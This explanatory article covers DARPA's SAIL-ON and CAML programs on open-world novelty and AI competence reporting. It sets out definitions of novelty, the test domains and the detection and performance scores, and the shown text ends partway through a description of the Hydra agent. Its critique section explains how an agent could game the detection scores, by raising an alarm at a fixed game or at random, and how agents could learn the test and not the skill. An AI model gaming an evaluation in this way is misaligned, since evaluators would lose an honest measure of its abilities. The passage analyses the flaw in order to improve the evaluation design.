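# DARPA's programs on open-world novelty and AI competence awareness: SAIL-ON and Competency-Aware Machine Learning

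## What the two programs were and why DARPA funded them

SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) and CAML (Competency-Aware Machine Learning) were research programs that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) started in 2019. DARPA is the part of the US Department of Defense that pays universities and companies to do high-risk research. Its Defense Sciences Office announced the two programs two weeks apart. AI systems that perform well in the conditions they were trained in can fail in other conditions, and keep failing without detecting the problem. Both programs addressed this weakness. SAIL-ON funded systems that would detect changes in their environment and adjust to them, while CAML funded systems that would estimate how well they would do a task and report the estimate to the people working with them.

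DARPA's 2019 announcement of SAIL-ON, *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments*, illustrates the problem with a game of chess whose rules change halfway through. The board might grow, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the object might become capturing all of the opponent's pawns. A person would work out the change after a few odd moves. An ordinary chess program would keep playing for checkmate, calculating as well as ever but under the old rules.

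### Agents, open worlds and calibration

An AI agent is a program that observes a situation, chooses an action and then observes the result. One common way to make an agent choose well is reinforcement learning. The agent tries actions many times, usually in a simulator, and training makes the actions that earned more of a numerical reward more likely. Another is planning, in which the agent uses a world model, either written by hand or learned, to predict what will happen next. It searches for a sequence of actions that the model predicts will reach the goal.

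Both methods depend on the rules not changing, but they fail in different ways when the rules do change. The reinforcement learner is left with responses fitted to the old rules, and often has no signal that they are out of date. The planner's plan no longer works, but the planner can compare what it predicted with what happened, which gives it some evidence that something is wrong.

Ordinary chess is a closed world because the designers of a chess program know all the pieces, rules and goals in advance. In an open world, any of these can change in ways the designers did not specify. Distribution shift is a broader term for any difference between the data or situations in a system's training and those it encounters in use. For example, a camera system trained only on daylight pictures encounters distribution shift at dusk. DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and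 Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), used the term novelty only for situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, their environment or their interactions.

CAML also depends on the idea of calibration, which is agreement between a system's stated confidence and its actual success rate. A well-calibrated system succeeds at 80% of the tasks to which it assigns 80% confidence. Calibration is separate from skill. A robot that opens only three doors in ten is bad at opening doors, but it is perfectly calibrated if it puts its chances at 30% each time. A system can lose calibration after a distribution shift, since it may still report 80% confidence when its real success rate has dropped to 40%.

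### SAIL-ON: agents for worlds that change

DARPA announced SAIL-ON on February 14, 2019 and posted the solicitation on March 15. Ted Senator, a program manager in the Defense Sciences Office, ran the program. He justified it mainly by the lack of data for military systems. In DARPA's announcement, he said self-driving cars had become workable because companies had collected data from tens of millions of miles of driving, including rare events, on roads with known rules. Collecting the same data was impractical for military vehicles that drive off-road in hostile country, let alone for autonomous systems in the air or at sea. Without that data, a system can't be retrained on a large dataset after each surprise, so it has to cope while it is running. Senator broke this into four steps: recognizing that the world has changed, working out how it changed, adapting the response, and updating the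 system's model of the world.

The solicitation backs this up with a short, critical history of AI. Expert systems, programs made of hand-written rules, broke easily and cost too much to keep up to date. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice it retrieved them without adapting them. Transfer learning, which reuses what a system learned on one task for another, takes careful engineering and happens before deployment. AlphaGo Zero and Libratus, which played Go and poker, generated huge amounts of their own training data, but in games whose rules never changed. DARPA also objected that researchers often tested their systems on novelties they had invented themselves.

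SAIL-ON's structure was an answer to that last complaint. DARPA split the work into three technical areas:

- **Novelty characterization and generation.** Each team here took one test domain, meaning a game, simulator or dataset in which agents could run, and wrote software to insert novelties into it. The domain had to be one that an existing AI system already handled, so that there was a baseline for the unmodified version.
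- **Open-world capabilities.** These teams built the agents. DARPA wanted general techniques, so each agent had to face several domains.
- **Evaluation and transition.** A government team, from government laboratories and federally funded research centers, would check the results independently and try the agents on a military application at the end.

The teams in the first area had to make their novelties hard to predict, both for the agents and for the researchers who built the agents. DARPA preferred software that generated novelties to software that picked them from a long prepared list. Having separate teams create the novelties is a much better design than letting researchers write their own tests, though the separation was only partial. Agent builders and novelty builders met about every six months, agreed on a shared software interface, and jointly maintained the program's classification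 of novelty types. An agent team could therefore know a good deal about what kinds of change to expect, even if it could not know which change was coming.

DARPA planned SAIL-ON as a 42-month program, with an 18-month first phase followed by two 12-month phases that it could decline to fund. *Want to Teach an AI Novelty?* (2020), from the University of Southern California's Viterbi engineering school, reports that the program began in November 2019 and was to continue until 2023, which is consistent with that plan. DARPA's program page, *SAIL-ON*, now marks it as complete but gives no end date. The Pentagon classed the work as basic research, so DARPA expected to put no restrictions on publication and strongly encouraged open-source software, which is largely why outsiders can judge SAIL-ON.

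Universities did much of the work. The University of Southern California and Purdue University formed a team around the board game Monopoly, and by July 2020 DARPA had allocated it $1.2 million, with more likely to follow. SRI International, a research institute in California, led another team with the University of Washington and the University of California, Irvine. Irvine's share was $1.6 million over three and a half years, according to UC Irvine's *ICS Researchers Receive $1.6M DARPA Grant to Advance Machine Learning*. These amounts give little idea of the program's total cost. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues built an agent named OpenMIND. In their slides on it, they thank four other teams in particular, from the University of Texas at Dallas, the Australian National University, Washington State University and the Naval Research Laboratory, for making objective evaluations possible.

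### CAML: machines that report their own competence

DARPA announced CAML slightly earlier, on January 31, 2019, and issued a solicitation on February 19. Jiangying Zhou was its first program manager. Lael Rudd was the project lead by March 2023, according to *CAML* (2023), a listing by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E).

Zhou focused on trust rather than Senator's concern, data. People who work with a machine need to know when to let it work on its own, when to supervise it, and which of several machines to send. DARPA's *Building Trusted Human-Machine Partnerships* (2019) describes a rider choosing between two self-driving cars on a rainy night. The first car reports that it can tell a person from an object in such conditions with 90 percent accuracy and has done the task more than 1,000 times. The second reports 99 percent accuracy but fewer than 100 runs. The announcement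 does not say which car to take. DARPA's point was that this information lets the rider make an informed choice.

The example shows why a competence statement (a system's report of its expected performance and the conditions that affect it) needs more than one number. Suppose for simplicity that a "run" is a single act of telling a person from an object. A car that was right 900 times in 1,000 has a true accuracy of roughly 88 to 92 percent, by the usual 95 percent confidence interval. A car that was right 98 times in 99 is very probably above 94 percent, so the rider should take the second car. But "fewer than 100" could also mean ten runs. Ten correct answers out of ten is a higher score, yet it is compatible with a true accuracy as low as 69 percent.

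StratML's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, a copy of the solicitation's text, contains the formal argument for the program. Learning systems could do well in familiar conditions, but they could not report their strategies, how complete their training was for a given task, what might influence their actions, or how likely they were to succeed. Users had to fall back on verification and validation, which means testing a system before use to predict how it will behave. This was increasingly unrealistic for people in the field because learning systems and their surroundings had grown so complex. Operators therefore had to manage the machine's actions themselves, which used up the labor the machine was meant to save.

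CAML had four technical areas, each building on the one before. The first was memory of experience, in which the system would record the conditions it had met, both those its designers had listed and those it discovered itself. The second was knowledge of its own strategies, in which the system would analyze its behavior, reduce it to general patterns and identify what those patterns depended on. The solicitation's example is a rule that a self-driving car might extract from its own driving, "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly." The third area combined the record and the rules into competence statements that a person could understand. The fourth was demonstration on military platforms. The program was to take four years, three for research and one for the demonstrations.

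DARPA made the job harder by excluding solutions handcrafted for one application and the development of new machine learning platforms, so the methods had to suit a broad class of existing systems. According to the text reproduced in Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks proposals for CAML program*, CAML would evaluate how accurately a machine communicated its competence, but not how people perceived that competence. This kept people's perceptions from affecting the measurement, but it sits oddly with the program's stated purpose. Zhou's case for the program depended on people making better decisions, and a hurried operator can misread or ignore even a perfectly accurate statement.

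Companies and research institutes held the main contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Four U.S. technology companies take on self-aware artificial intelligence (AI)* lists four awards from September and October 2019 totaling $20.9 million: about $6 million to Raytheon BBN Technologies, $5.4 million to Teledyne Scientific & Imaging, $4.9 million to BAE Systems and $4.7 million to SRI International. Ilana Heintz led the Raytheon BBN work, according to ASDNews (2020). Universities also took part. Researchers at the University of Texas at Austin studied how robots can model the competence of their own perception, according to UT Austin's *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning*. Arizona Board of Regents' *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) project* records an award of $135,030 that ran from January 2021 to November 2022.

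The main contracts average a little over $5 million a year over four years, which is modest by DARPA's standards. For fiscal 2023, the agency asked Congress for $4.1 billion, including $412 million for AI, according to C4ISRNET's *DARPA budget request seeks to bolster critical defense technologies* (2022). DARPA's *CAML* page marks the program as complete without giving a date, as with SAIL-ON.

### Has the world changed, and can the system do this task now?

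SAIL-ON addressed whether the world has changed, while CAML addressed whether the system can do its current task. An ideal system would answer both questions, since it may be unable to do a task even when nothing has changed, or still able to do it after a change.

Detecting novelty is a different problem from recognizing when a system will perform badly. If the only new rule in the chess program's game concerns a move that neither player has any reason to make, the program will play as well as before. A self-driving car that has always been bad at recognizing people at night in the rain may have driven in those conditions hundreds of times. It would have nothing new to detect, but a person should still take over driving on a rainy night.

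The two abilities also depend on each other, though neither announcement discusses this at length. A car's report that it is 99 percent accurate at night in the rain is based on its past performance in those conditions. If something changes that the car's record of conditions does not cover, such as a new kind of reflective clothing that confuses its sensors, the car will keep reporting 99 percent until some other mechanism detects the change. A competence estimate is therefore only as good as the system's ability to recognize the conditions it is in. Detecting a change is also not enough by itself, because an agent or its operator can know that the rules are different without knowing how much worse the agent will now perform.

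The programs also gave people different roles. None of Senator's four steps for SAIL-ON involves informing a person. In its solicitation, DARPA asked SAIL-ON teams to explain how they would minimize or eliminate the need for human intervention, and in its announcement it anticipated machines that could observe, orient, decide and act by themselves. An agent could therefore succeed completely by SAIL-ON's measures without its operator ever learning that the world and the agent's behavior had changed. CAML was designed for an operator who would read the machine's statement about its competence and decide how much freedom to give it.

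### Related and later programs

Both programs fit into DARPA's wider work on AI. In July 2018 the agency launched a broad effort called Artificial Intelligence Exploration, which Defense One (2018) described as a push for "third wave" tools with reasoning and a sense of context. In the same article, John Everett, deputy director of another DARPA office, complained that impressive advances tended to make AI systems seem more capable than they were. DARPA's basic-research budget of March 2019, *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), includes a plan to start work on AI that handles "unknown unknowns" gracefully. The description closely resembles SAIL-ON, although the entry does not name it. The same budget lists $16.5 million in fiscal 2020 for work on a scientific basis for the performance and limits of AI, and it describes an existing program, Lifelong Learning Machines, on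 systems that continue to learn as they operate.

Of the later programs, DARPA's *Learning Introspective Control (LINC)* (2021) joins the two aims most directly, and it began before either SAIL-ON or CAML had finished. It sought machine learning that would let physical systems respond to events their designers had not predicted, and keep the operator informed. The goal was to combine SAIL-ON's adaptation with something like CAML's reporting, for machines that have to stay under control while they move.

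AI Quantified (AIQ), which followed in 2024, is closer to CAML's subject. DARPA asked for ways to assess and understand what AI systems can do, with the aim of mathematical guarantees on the performance of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like). In both programs, DARPA wanted to know in advance how well a system would perform, but under AIQ analysts would establish the guarantees, whereas a CAML system was meant to assess itself in the field as conditions changed. AIQ also came from a different part of the agency, the Information Innovation Office, so it seems safer to call it a second attempt at the same problem than a continuation of CAML.

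Two other DARPA calls also concern dependable AI but are less closely related to either program's aim. In 2022, DARPA solicited work for ANSR on combining symbolic reasoning with data-driven learning to make systems robust and trustworthy. According to Tel Aviv University's *DARPA (DSO) Disruption Opportunity*, CLARA is a $2 million call from the Defense Sciences Office on high-assurance systems built from many learning and reasoning components, with proposals due in April 2026.

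## How novelty was defined, generated and scored

DARPA defined novelty as a situation that violates implicit or explicit assumptions. This was too loose to build tests on because it did not specify whose assumptions count, or whether a change that no sensor can detect is a novelty. With DARPA funding, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021) proposed a more exact account in *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*. An extended version, *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020), works through the theory on a simple control problem.

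### Novel to the world, but not to the agent

In the theory, a world state w describes everything about the world that is relevant to the task at one moment. The agent has access to w only through an observation x = P(w), where the perceptual operator P represents the sensors and any processing of their data outside the agent. The agent then applies a recognition function, which takes the observation and its current internal state and returns a new internal state and an action. Some internal states are reserved for indicating that something is new.

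The theory also needs a record, E, of every world state the agent has gone through. E is not the agent's memory, and an agent may have stored very little of it. A dissimilarity measure D gives a number for how much two world states differ in ways that matter to the task, so two physically distinct states can have a dissimilarity of zero. A threshold δ sets how much difference to tolerate. Boult and colleagues then define novelty separately at each level:

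- **World novelty.** A state w′ is novel to the world if D(w, w′) > δ for every w in E.
- **Observation novelty.** The test is the same, but it uses a second dissimilarity measure, which compares the two states as they appear through P, and a second threshold.
- **Agent novelty.** The recognition function puts the agent into one of the internal states reserved for new things.

A change can be novel to the world but not to the agent. Boult and colleagues call the novelty imperceptible if the sensors don't register it. They call it ignored if the observation differs but the recognition function matches it to a familiar state, for example when an image classifier confidently labels an unknown species as a sparrow. Conversely, a transmission glitch can make a familiar scene look new, and the agent then reports a "faux" novelty.

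The theory measures a novelty's harm separately, as regret, which is the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available in the same world. An agent loses nothing by ignoring a novelty with zero regret.

### The theory applied to CartPole

In CartPole, a standard control problem, a pole is hinged to a cart, and every 0.02 seconds the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The attempt fails if the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the center. The world state includes gravity (9.8 by default), the masses of the cart and pole, the pole's length, the force of each push (10) and any steady sideways force on the cart (0). The agent observes only the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, so it has to infer gravity from how those four values change.

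The obvious choice for D, the straight-line distance between two lists of numbers, works badly here. It depends on the units, and it treats a different starting angle as a different world. Boult and colleagues compare predictions instead. They take an agent that acts optimally in the old world w and put it in the new world w′. At each step they calculate where its action would lead under the old physics and where it leads under the new physics:

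D(w, w′) = average over all steps of (next observation under w − next observation under w′)²

Both calculations start from the same observed state and use the same action, so a different starting angle does not increase D. In effect, D is the prediction error of an expert who knows only the environment before the novelty was introduced.

If a steady sideways force of 1 begins to act on the cart, the simulator's equations of motion imply that its velocity after each step will differ by about 0.02 meters per second from the old model's prediction. The simulator adds no noise, so an agent with an exact model could detect the discrepancy after one step. With a real cart and imperfect sensors, the detection threshold would need to be higher, and detection would take longer.

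Boult and colleagues were surprised to find that changing gravity or the force of the push, within a reasonable range, did not affect the performance of an optimal agent that kept its old model. The agent's forecasts were wrong, but it only has to choose between left and right, and the best choice was usually unchanged. A sideways force did reduce performance, because it changes which push is correct. Above a force of 10, the pole falls whatever the agent does. Regret is zero in this case too, because even the best action fails, so zero regret does not distinguish a harmless novelty from one that no agent can overcome.

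The same example can produce an imperceptible novelty. If the simulator contained a second cart that the agent couldn't observe and that never touched the first, any change to the second cart would be novel to the world but wouldn't appear in the agent's observations.

Other researchers in the program defined novelty more narrowly. Musliner and colleagues, following the AI researcher Pat Langley, define it as a detectable, sudden and persistent change to the agent's environment, which rules out the hidden cart. Langley's paper *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019) frames the problem as one of unannounced changes that degrade performance, which also rules out the harmless change in gravity. Under that framing, an agent that doesn't report a harmless change has behaved sensibly, but SAIL-ON's detection scores count it as a miss.

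### Eight types of novelty

DARPA's solicitation included a prototype list of novelty levels and invited bidders to correct it. Early in the program, the teams used a short scale. *Science Birds Novelty*, by Xue, Pinto and colleagues, describes it for its own test domain. Level 0 was a new instance of a familiar kind, such as a game level the agent had not played, and did not count as a change in the world. Level 1 was a new class of object, level 2 a changed attribute of a familiar object, and level 3 a changed representation, such as an upside-down image.

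The final list has eight types of novelty, each covering the three early levels: new classes, attributes and representations. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) gives the list with examples from chess. Senator, who ran SAIL-ON for DARPA, is one of the co-authors.

| Type | What changes | Example in chess |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | Things without a will of their own | The board gains columns |
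| Agents | Things with a will of their own | The opponent uses a new opening strategy |
| Actions | How other agents behave | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Fixed relationships between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | What happens when things affect each other | A player who captures a piece also loses one |
| Environment | Features that belong to no particular thing | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
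| Goals | What other agents are trying to achieve | A player wins by capturing one piece of each type |
| Events | Chains of change that no agent directly causes | Captured pieces return to the board after a delay |

The teams introduced the types gradually. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (Doctor, Task and colleagues, 2023) assigns objects to the program's first phase, the next four types to the second, and the remaining three to the third. The environment type was still called "rules" at that time. The teams also graded novelties as easy, medium or hard.

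The list is a useful checklist, but its boundaries are not always clear. The goals type officially covers the objectives of other agents, yet the chess example changes what the tested agent has to do to win. An opponent that only thinks for longer may not affect play at all.

### The test domains

DARPA selected ten teams to build agents and six to build and run tests. The domains are either interactive or perceptual. In interactive domains, the agent acts and gets feedback from the results. In perceptual domains, it classifies what it is shown and learns whether it was right only if someone supplies labels.

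**Monopoly.** The University of Southern California's simulator, GNOME, runs the US version of the board game with four players and 40 spaces. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes how a small edit can change the strategy. A player must normally own every property of a color before building on any of them. If Boardwalk changes from blue to lime green, which no other property has, its owner can build on it immediately. The owner of Park Place can too, because it is now the only blue property. If both turn lime green, the change has no real effect. GNOME can also add dice. Oriental Avenue and Connecticut Avenue, which share a color, are three spaces apart, so the chance of moving from one to the other in a single roll is 1 in 18 with two dice, 1 in 216 with three and zero with four. Extra dice therefore make color monopolies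 less profitable, while owning all four railroads remains lucrative. GNOME supports hundreds of such novelties, singly or in combination.

**Science Birds** is a research clone of Angry Birds, in which the player fires birds from a slingshot at pigs sheltering behind blocks. The Australian National University's team gave agents a screenshot and an exact list of the objects on screen, so that poor computer vision would not affect the results of a test of physical reasoning. Some of the novelties are visible, such as a new kind of bird. Others show up only in play, such as one that raises the red bird's bounciness from 0.3 to 0.9 without changing its appearance.

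The University of Texas at Dallas built the Polycraft domain on Minecraft, a game of gathering materials and making things from them. Musliner and colleagues describe a novelty with an axe, which reduces the effort of cutting trees into logs. An agent that already has the axe should use it, but an agent given only the recipe should report the novelty and carry on as before, because making the axe takes more effort than it can save in one game.

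**CartPole and ViZDoom.** The program used CartPole, including a three-dimensional version, and ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom.

**Perceptual datasets.** DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics*, part of the program's software documentation, lists the tasks as image classification, document transcription and human activity recognition. A classifier started with its known classes and one extra class for everything unknown. The software also supported a harder task, in which the agent sorted the unknown items into new classes of its own, but DARPA's evaluation did not use this task, according to DARPA SAIL-ON's *Continuous Open-set Novelty Detection, Discovery, Adaptation (CONDDA)*.

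By the end of SAIL-ON, each agent had to handle all eight types of novelty in three domains and in a separate military simulation. The simulation's scoring tied detection to the mission's result. In the first scenario of *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023), an agent scores 1 if it detects and correctly characterizes the novelty and destroys its target, and 0.5 if it understands the novelty only well enough to justify aborting the mission. Outside this scenario, SAIL-ON's measures gave no credit for deciding to stop.

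### A trial, step by step

*Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, by Pinto, Renz and colleagues, describes the procedure that the program's domains shared. An episode here is one game or one item to classify.

1. The agent trains on ordinary episodes only. So does a baseline agent, which is a strong conventional system with no machinery for handling novelty.
2. The trial opens with more ordinary episodes. The agent gets one attempt at each, in a fixed order, and does not know how many there will be.
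3. At some episode the evaluators introduce a novelty, without telling the agent. The novelty then stays until the end of the trial.
4. For every episode, the agent reports a probability that the world has changed, and the evaluators record it together with the agent's task score. A probability above a threshold that the agent has declared counts as an alarm.
5. The baseline agent goes through the trial too, for comparison.
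6. The evaluators reset the agent to its original state and start another trial, with the onset at a different point.

The program tested agents under two conditions. In "System Detection", the agent had to discover the change itself, as in the steps above. In "Given Detection", the evaluators told it that a novelty had arrived. Comparing the results helps show why an agent failed. An agent that recovers only when told has a problem with detection. One that does equally badly in both conditions either cannot adapt or is in a world where no agent could do better.

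### The detection and performance scores

Accuracy and other standard measures for classifiers suit these trials badly. Pinto and colleagues tested two agents on 18 novelties in Science Birds, with 50 trials for each. One agent never detected one of the novelties but had an accuracy of 0.16 on it. The other correctly detected a different novelty in 54% of trials but had an accuracy of 0.14, because its alarms came after about 53 novel games on average and each of those games counts as an error. In another case, accuracy was 0.93 even though the agent raised a false alarm in 16% of trials.

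The program therefore scored detection by whole trials. Holder and colleagues list three measures:

- **CDT** (correctly detected trials) is the share of trials with at least one alarm after the onset and none before it.
- **FP** (false positives) is the share of trials with an alarm before the onset.
- **FN-CDT** is the average number of novel episodes that pass before the alarm, calculated only over correctly detected trials.

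Two formulas measure how well the agent performs the task after the change:

NRP (novelty reaction performance) = agent's average score after onset ÷ baseline's average score before onset

PTI (performance task improvement) = agent's average score after onset ÷ (agent's average score after onset + baseline's average score after onset)

An NRP of 1 means the agent does as well in the changed world as a good conventional system did in the old one. A PTI of 0.5 means the agent does no better in the changed world than a system that doesn't try to adapt. The program calculated both measures over all the episodes after the novelty began and over the first 10% of them. It also calculated PTI over the last 10%.

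The following invented trial has 100 episodes. The novelty arrives at episode 40, and the agent raises its alarm at episode 46. The baseline averages 80 points per episode before the novelty arrives and 30 after. The agent averages 60 points over the 61 novel episodes, starting at 30 in the first six and reaching 75 in the last six. The right-hand column shows the results if the agent plays identically but raises its alarm at episode 30.

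| Measure | Calculation | Alarm at 46 | Alarm at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly detected trial | | Yes | No |
| False-positive trial | | No | Yes |
| Novel episodes missed | 46 − 40 | 6 | Not counted |
| NRP, all novel episodes | 60 ÷ 80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| NRP, first 10% | 30 ÷ 80 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| PTI, all novel episodes | 60 ÷ (60 + 30) | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| PTI, first 10% | 30 ÷ (30 + 30) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
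| PTI, last 10% | 75 ÷ (75 + 30) | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The early alarm fails the trial, even if a second, correct alarm follows at episode 46. Pinto and colleagues justify this rule by arguing that an agent can't predict how many ordinary episodes remain, so an alarm one episode too early is no better than one thirty episodes too early. Failed trials are also excluded from the average delay. An agent that often raises false alarms can therefore still have a short average delay, so this score can't be interpreted without the other two detection scores.

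The performance scores do not change at all, which is a gap in the design. A real agent that wrongly concluded at episode 30 that the world had changed might play worse from episode 30 to 39. Holder and colleagues expect a novelty-aware agent to match the baseline before the change, but none of their eight measures tests this. NRP takes its "before" score from the baseline and PTI uses only performance after the onset, so neither would register the lost points.

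Researchers also used different versions of these formulas, so anyone comparing published results has to check which one was used. Pinto and colleagues define NRP as the agent's score divided by the sum of the two scores, which would change 0.75 to 60 ÷ (80 + 60), or 0.43. The software documentation defines PTI for the final episodes as a plain ratio, which would change 0.71 to 75 ÷ 30, or 2.5. *NovPhy* (2023), a later set of physics tests in Science Birds, includes the episode with the alarm when counting the delay, so the best possible delay is 1 and the delay in the invented trial would be 7.

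### Why the onset had to stay hidden

Anyone who knows how the trials are laid out can easily beat the detection scores. At the 2021 Angry Birds AI competition, Xue and colleagues ran a novelty track with a similar procedure. Each trial with a novelty had between 0 and 10 ordinary games followed by exactly 40 novel ones. To calculate the detection score, they subtracted the average delay from 40 and multiplied the result by the share of correctly detected trials. The delay included the game that triggered the alarm. The best of the six entrants scored 26.3.

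A program that ignored the game and always raised its alarm at game 11 would detect 100% of these trials correctly, because game 11 is novel in every one. Its delay would be at most 11 games, so it would score at least 29 and win. No entrant could have done this deliberately, because the organizers had kept the layout secret. But the scores depended heavily on that secrecy, and a high detection score would mean little if the layout leaked.

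Even without a leak, an agent could detect novelty by guessing. In a trial with 10 ordinary games followed by 40 novel ones, an alarm at a randomly chosen game is correct 80% of the time. If an agent has no means of detecting a novelty, a random alarm is therefore far better than silence. When Musliner and colleagues removed a partly random detector from their Science Birds agent, it produced fewer false positives but also correctly detected novelty in fewer trials. They concluded that false positives were an advantage in an evaluation where novelty was so common. Outside such tests, changes are rare, and the same detector would mostly produce false alarms. Longer ordinary stretches and more trials without novelty would have made the detection scores more informative.

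### Can novelties that people write stand for real surprises?

Boult and colleagues, who worked on SAIL-ON, argue that any procedure for generating novelties defines a closed world, because it can produce only what its rules allow. They prefer a theory that can judge whether an input is novel without generating any novelties. The program nevertheless depended on generators, and Holder and colleagues concede that the true open-world tasks are the ones nobody has thought of yet.

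The designers' best reply is that novelty is relative to an agent's experience. A lime-green Boardwalk was new to the agent and its builders, though not to the person who programmed the color. Kejriwal and Thomas claim only that, because other people write the novelties in their simulator, agent builders cannot pick whichever design happens to suit the test. The domain teams released a few example novelties of each type and ran the evaluations on others they had not revealed. Xue and colleagues add that researchers can seldom insert novelties into the real world, let alone control exactly what changes and when.

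This reply seems to justify treating the tests as a measure of how an agent copes with changes that are new to it, but it does not show that the changes resemble those an agent would meet outside a simulator. In *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* (2022), Langley imagines a drone exploring the Amazon rainforest. A spider's web might tangle a rotor, a large bird might attack, an updraft might pull the drone off course, fog might close in, or humidity might cause intermittent shorts in the camera controller. Several of these could happen at once, and some, such as the fog and the shorts, could come and go. A SAIL-ON trial contained at most one change, which began abruptly and never ended. Pinto and colleagues assume that an agent has been told to expect only one change per trial. Such an agent could stop looking for changes after its first alarm, which would be unsafe in the rainforest.

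*Human in the Loop Novelty Generation* (2023) describes a method in which people help create novelties for the Monopoly simulator. Each novelty's "viability" depends on how much it affects one reinforcement learning agent's results, and an effect above 9% counts as high. This is a sensible way to avoid wasting tests on changes that do nothing, but it favors novelties that are hard for that particular agent. An agent of a different design may find them easy.

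The slides from Musliner and colleagues include another awkward case, in a lesson that reads "Simulation Bug or Novelty?" Because nobody planned it, a bug may be the closest a simulator can come to real novelty. Yet an agent that reported a bug before the planned novelty began would fail the trial.

Agents may also become good at the test rather than at coping with change. Xu (2024), in *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?*, argues that partly open worlds encourage problem-specific skills and that only a fully open world can test intelligence. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) argues that once the tasks and scoring of game-like environments become stable, these environments can turn into another proxy for the ability they were meant to measure. In SAIL-ON's final phase, agents even had to describe novelties in a language that their builders had agreed on with the domain teams. Testing each agent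 in several domains penalizes tricks that suit a single game, but it protects less against over-reliance on the eight novelty types, which were the same in every domain.

Holder and colleagues admit that hiding the novelties makes it hard for peer reviewers to verify results, though they consider it essential. Tests on messy real tasks have different drawbacks. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), which uses "open-world" for realistic, open-ended tasks, acknowledges that such tests are hard to reproduce and cannot cleanly rank models. SAIL-ON favored control over realism, which was probably the right choice for a basic research program that had to compare ten teams' agents.

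The trials also could not measure antifragility, the ability to adapt quickly to adverse events and become better at handling them, as the immune system does. Some of the field's own researchers now want this ability most. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes weak, semi-strong and strong forms of open-world learning and argues that a fully developed system should be antifragile. SAIL-ON's evaluators reset each agent after every trial, and no trial had more than one novelty, so agents could not improve from one novelty to the next. The resets had a good statistical purpose, which was to ensure that every trial tested the same agent, but testing for antifragility would require long runs with many changes and no reset.

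### Are the scores comparable across domains?

NRP and PTI are unitless ratios, so a Monopoly win rate and a Science Birds score both become a number near 1 or 0.5. There are several reasons to be careful about comparing or averaging these numbers.

NRP depends on how well any agent can perform in the new world. Pinto and colleagues divide novelties into bonus, neutral and hazard, according to whether the best possible agent would do better than, about the same as or worse than the baseline did before the change. If a hazard limits every agent to 40 points where the baseline used to get 80, a perfect agent has an NRP of 0.5. When the novelty is a bonus, even an agent that learns nothing can exceed 1. In one of their hazard cases, an agent adapted well to a world in which little was achievable. It scored only 0.12 by their version of NRP, but 0.74 by a measure that, like PTI, compares the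 agent with the baseline in the changed world.

PTI solves that problem but has two others. If the novelty reduces the baseline's score to zero, any agent that scores a single point gets a perfect PTI of 1. PTI also depends on the quality of the baseline, which differed between domains, and a weak baseline raises every new agent's PTI. Science Birds had no clear best agent, so Pinto and colleagues used the mean score of three former competition entrants as the baseline.

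Neither ratio distinguishes adaptation from resilience. In CartPole, an agent that never notices a change in gravity can keep balancing the pole, and its NRP will be high. Holder and colleagues report that a novelty did not affect some agents in the program because their methods did not depend on the detail that had changed. This may be just as good for an operator, but the score isn't evidence that an agent can detect a change and learn from it unless the researchers also check what the agent detected and whether it changed its behavior.

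Members of the program tried to develop a common scale of difficulty, hoping to predict how much trouble an agent would have when moving from one domain to another. Doctor and colleagues separate the complexity of a domain, which is the space of possibilities in it, from the difficulty of a specific novelty within it. They divide complexity into an intrinsic part, which exists whatever agent is present, and an extrinsic part, which depends on the agent's skills and goals. *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (Doctor, Kejriwal and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller treatment and proposes three families of measures: dimensionality, sparsity and diversity.

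Their example of an underwater robot shows why the prediction matters. Its planning software was built for a simulator in which every change in perception reflected a real change in the world. In the sea, sensor noise produces many different readings of effectively the same situation. The software would keep detecting mismatches between its model and its sensors, and could get stuck making new plans while the robot froze or drifted off course. The engineers had to simplify the sensor data before the planner could use it. In SAIL-ON's terms, an agent with an excellent detection score in a clean simulator could raise continual false alarms in the water.

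Complexity measures did not give the program a common scale. In 2025, Holder and colleagues wrote that there was still no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance, and that difficulty depends heavily on the agent's abilities. If one agent has an NRP of 0.9 in Monopoly and another has 0.6 in Polycraft, nobody can tell whether the first agent is better or faced easier novelties. Comparisons are much more reliable between agents that faced the same novelties in the same domain, with the same baseline and formula.

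## How agents detected that the world had changed

After every episode of a SAIL-ON trial, an agent had to report how likely it was that the world had changed. Agents estimated this by comparing the episode with a world model's predictions, a set of familiar classes, or explicit rules. Several used more than one of these methods.

### Prediction errors in a hand-written model

Hydra is a planning agent from the Palo Alto Research Center and Ben-Gurion University. Piotrowski, Stern and colleagues (2023) acknowledge SAIL-ON funding for it in *Learning to Operate in Open Worlds by Adapting Planning Models*, a short paper on CartPole. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023) give a fuller account in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, which also covers Science Birds and the main Polycraft task, making a pogo stick. Hydra's central check has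 four steps:

1. The agent makes a plan using a hand-written model of the domain, carries it out and records each state it observes.
2. It simulates the same plan in its model, which gives the states it should have observed.
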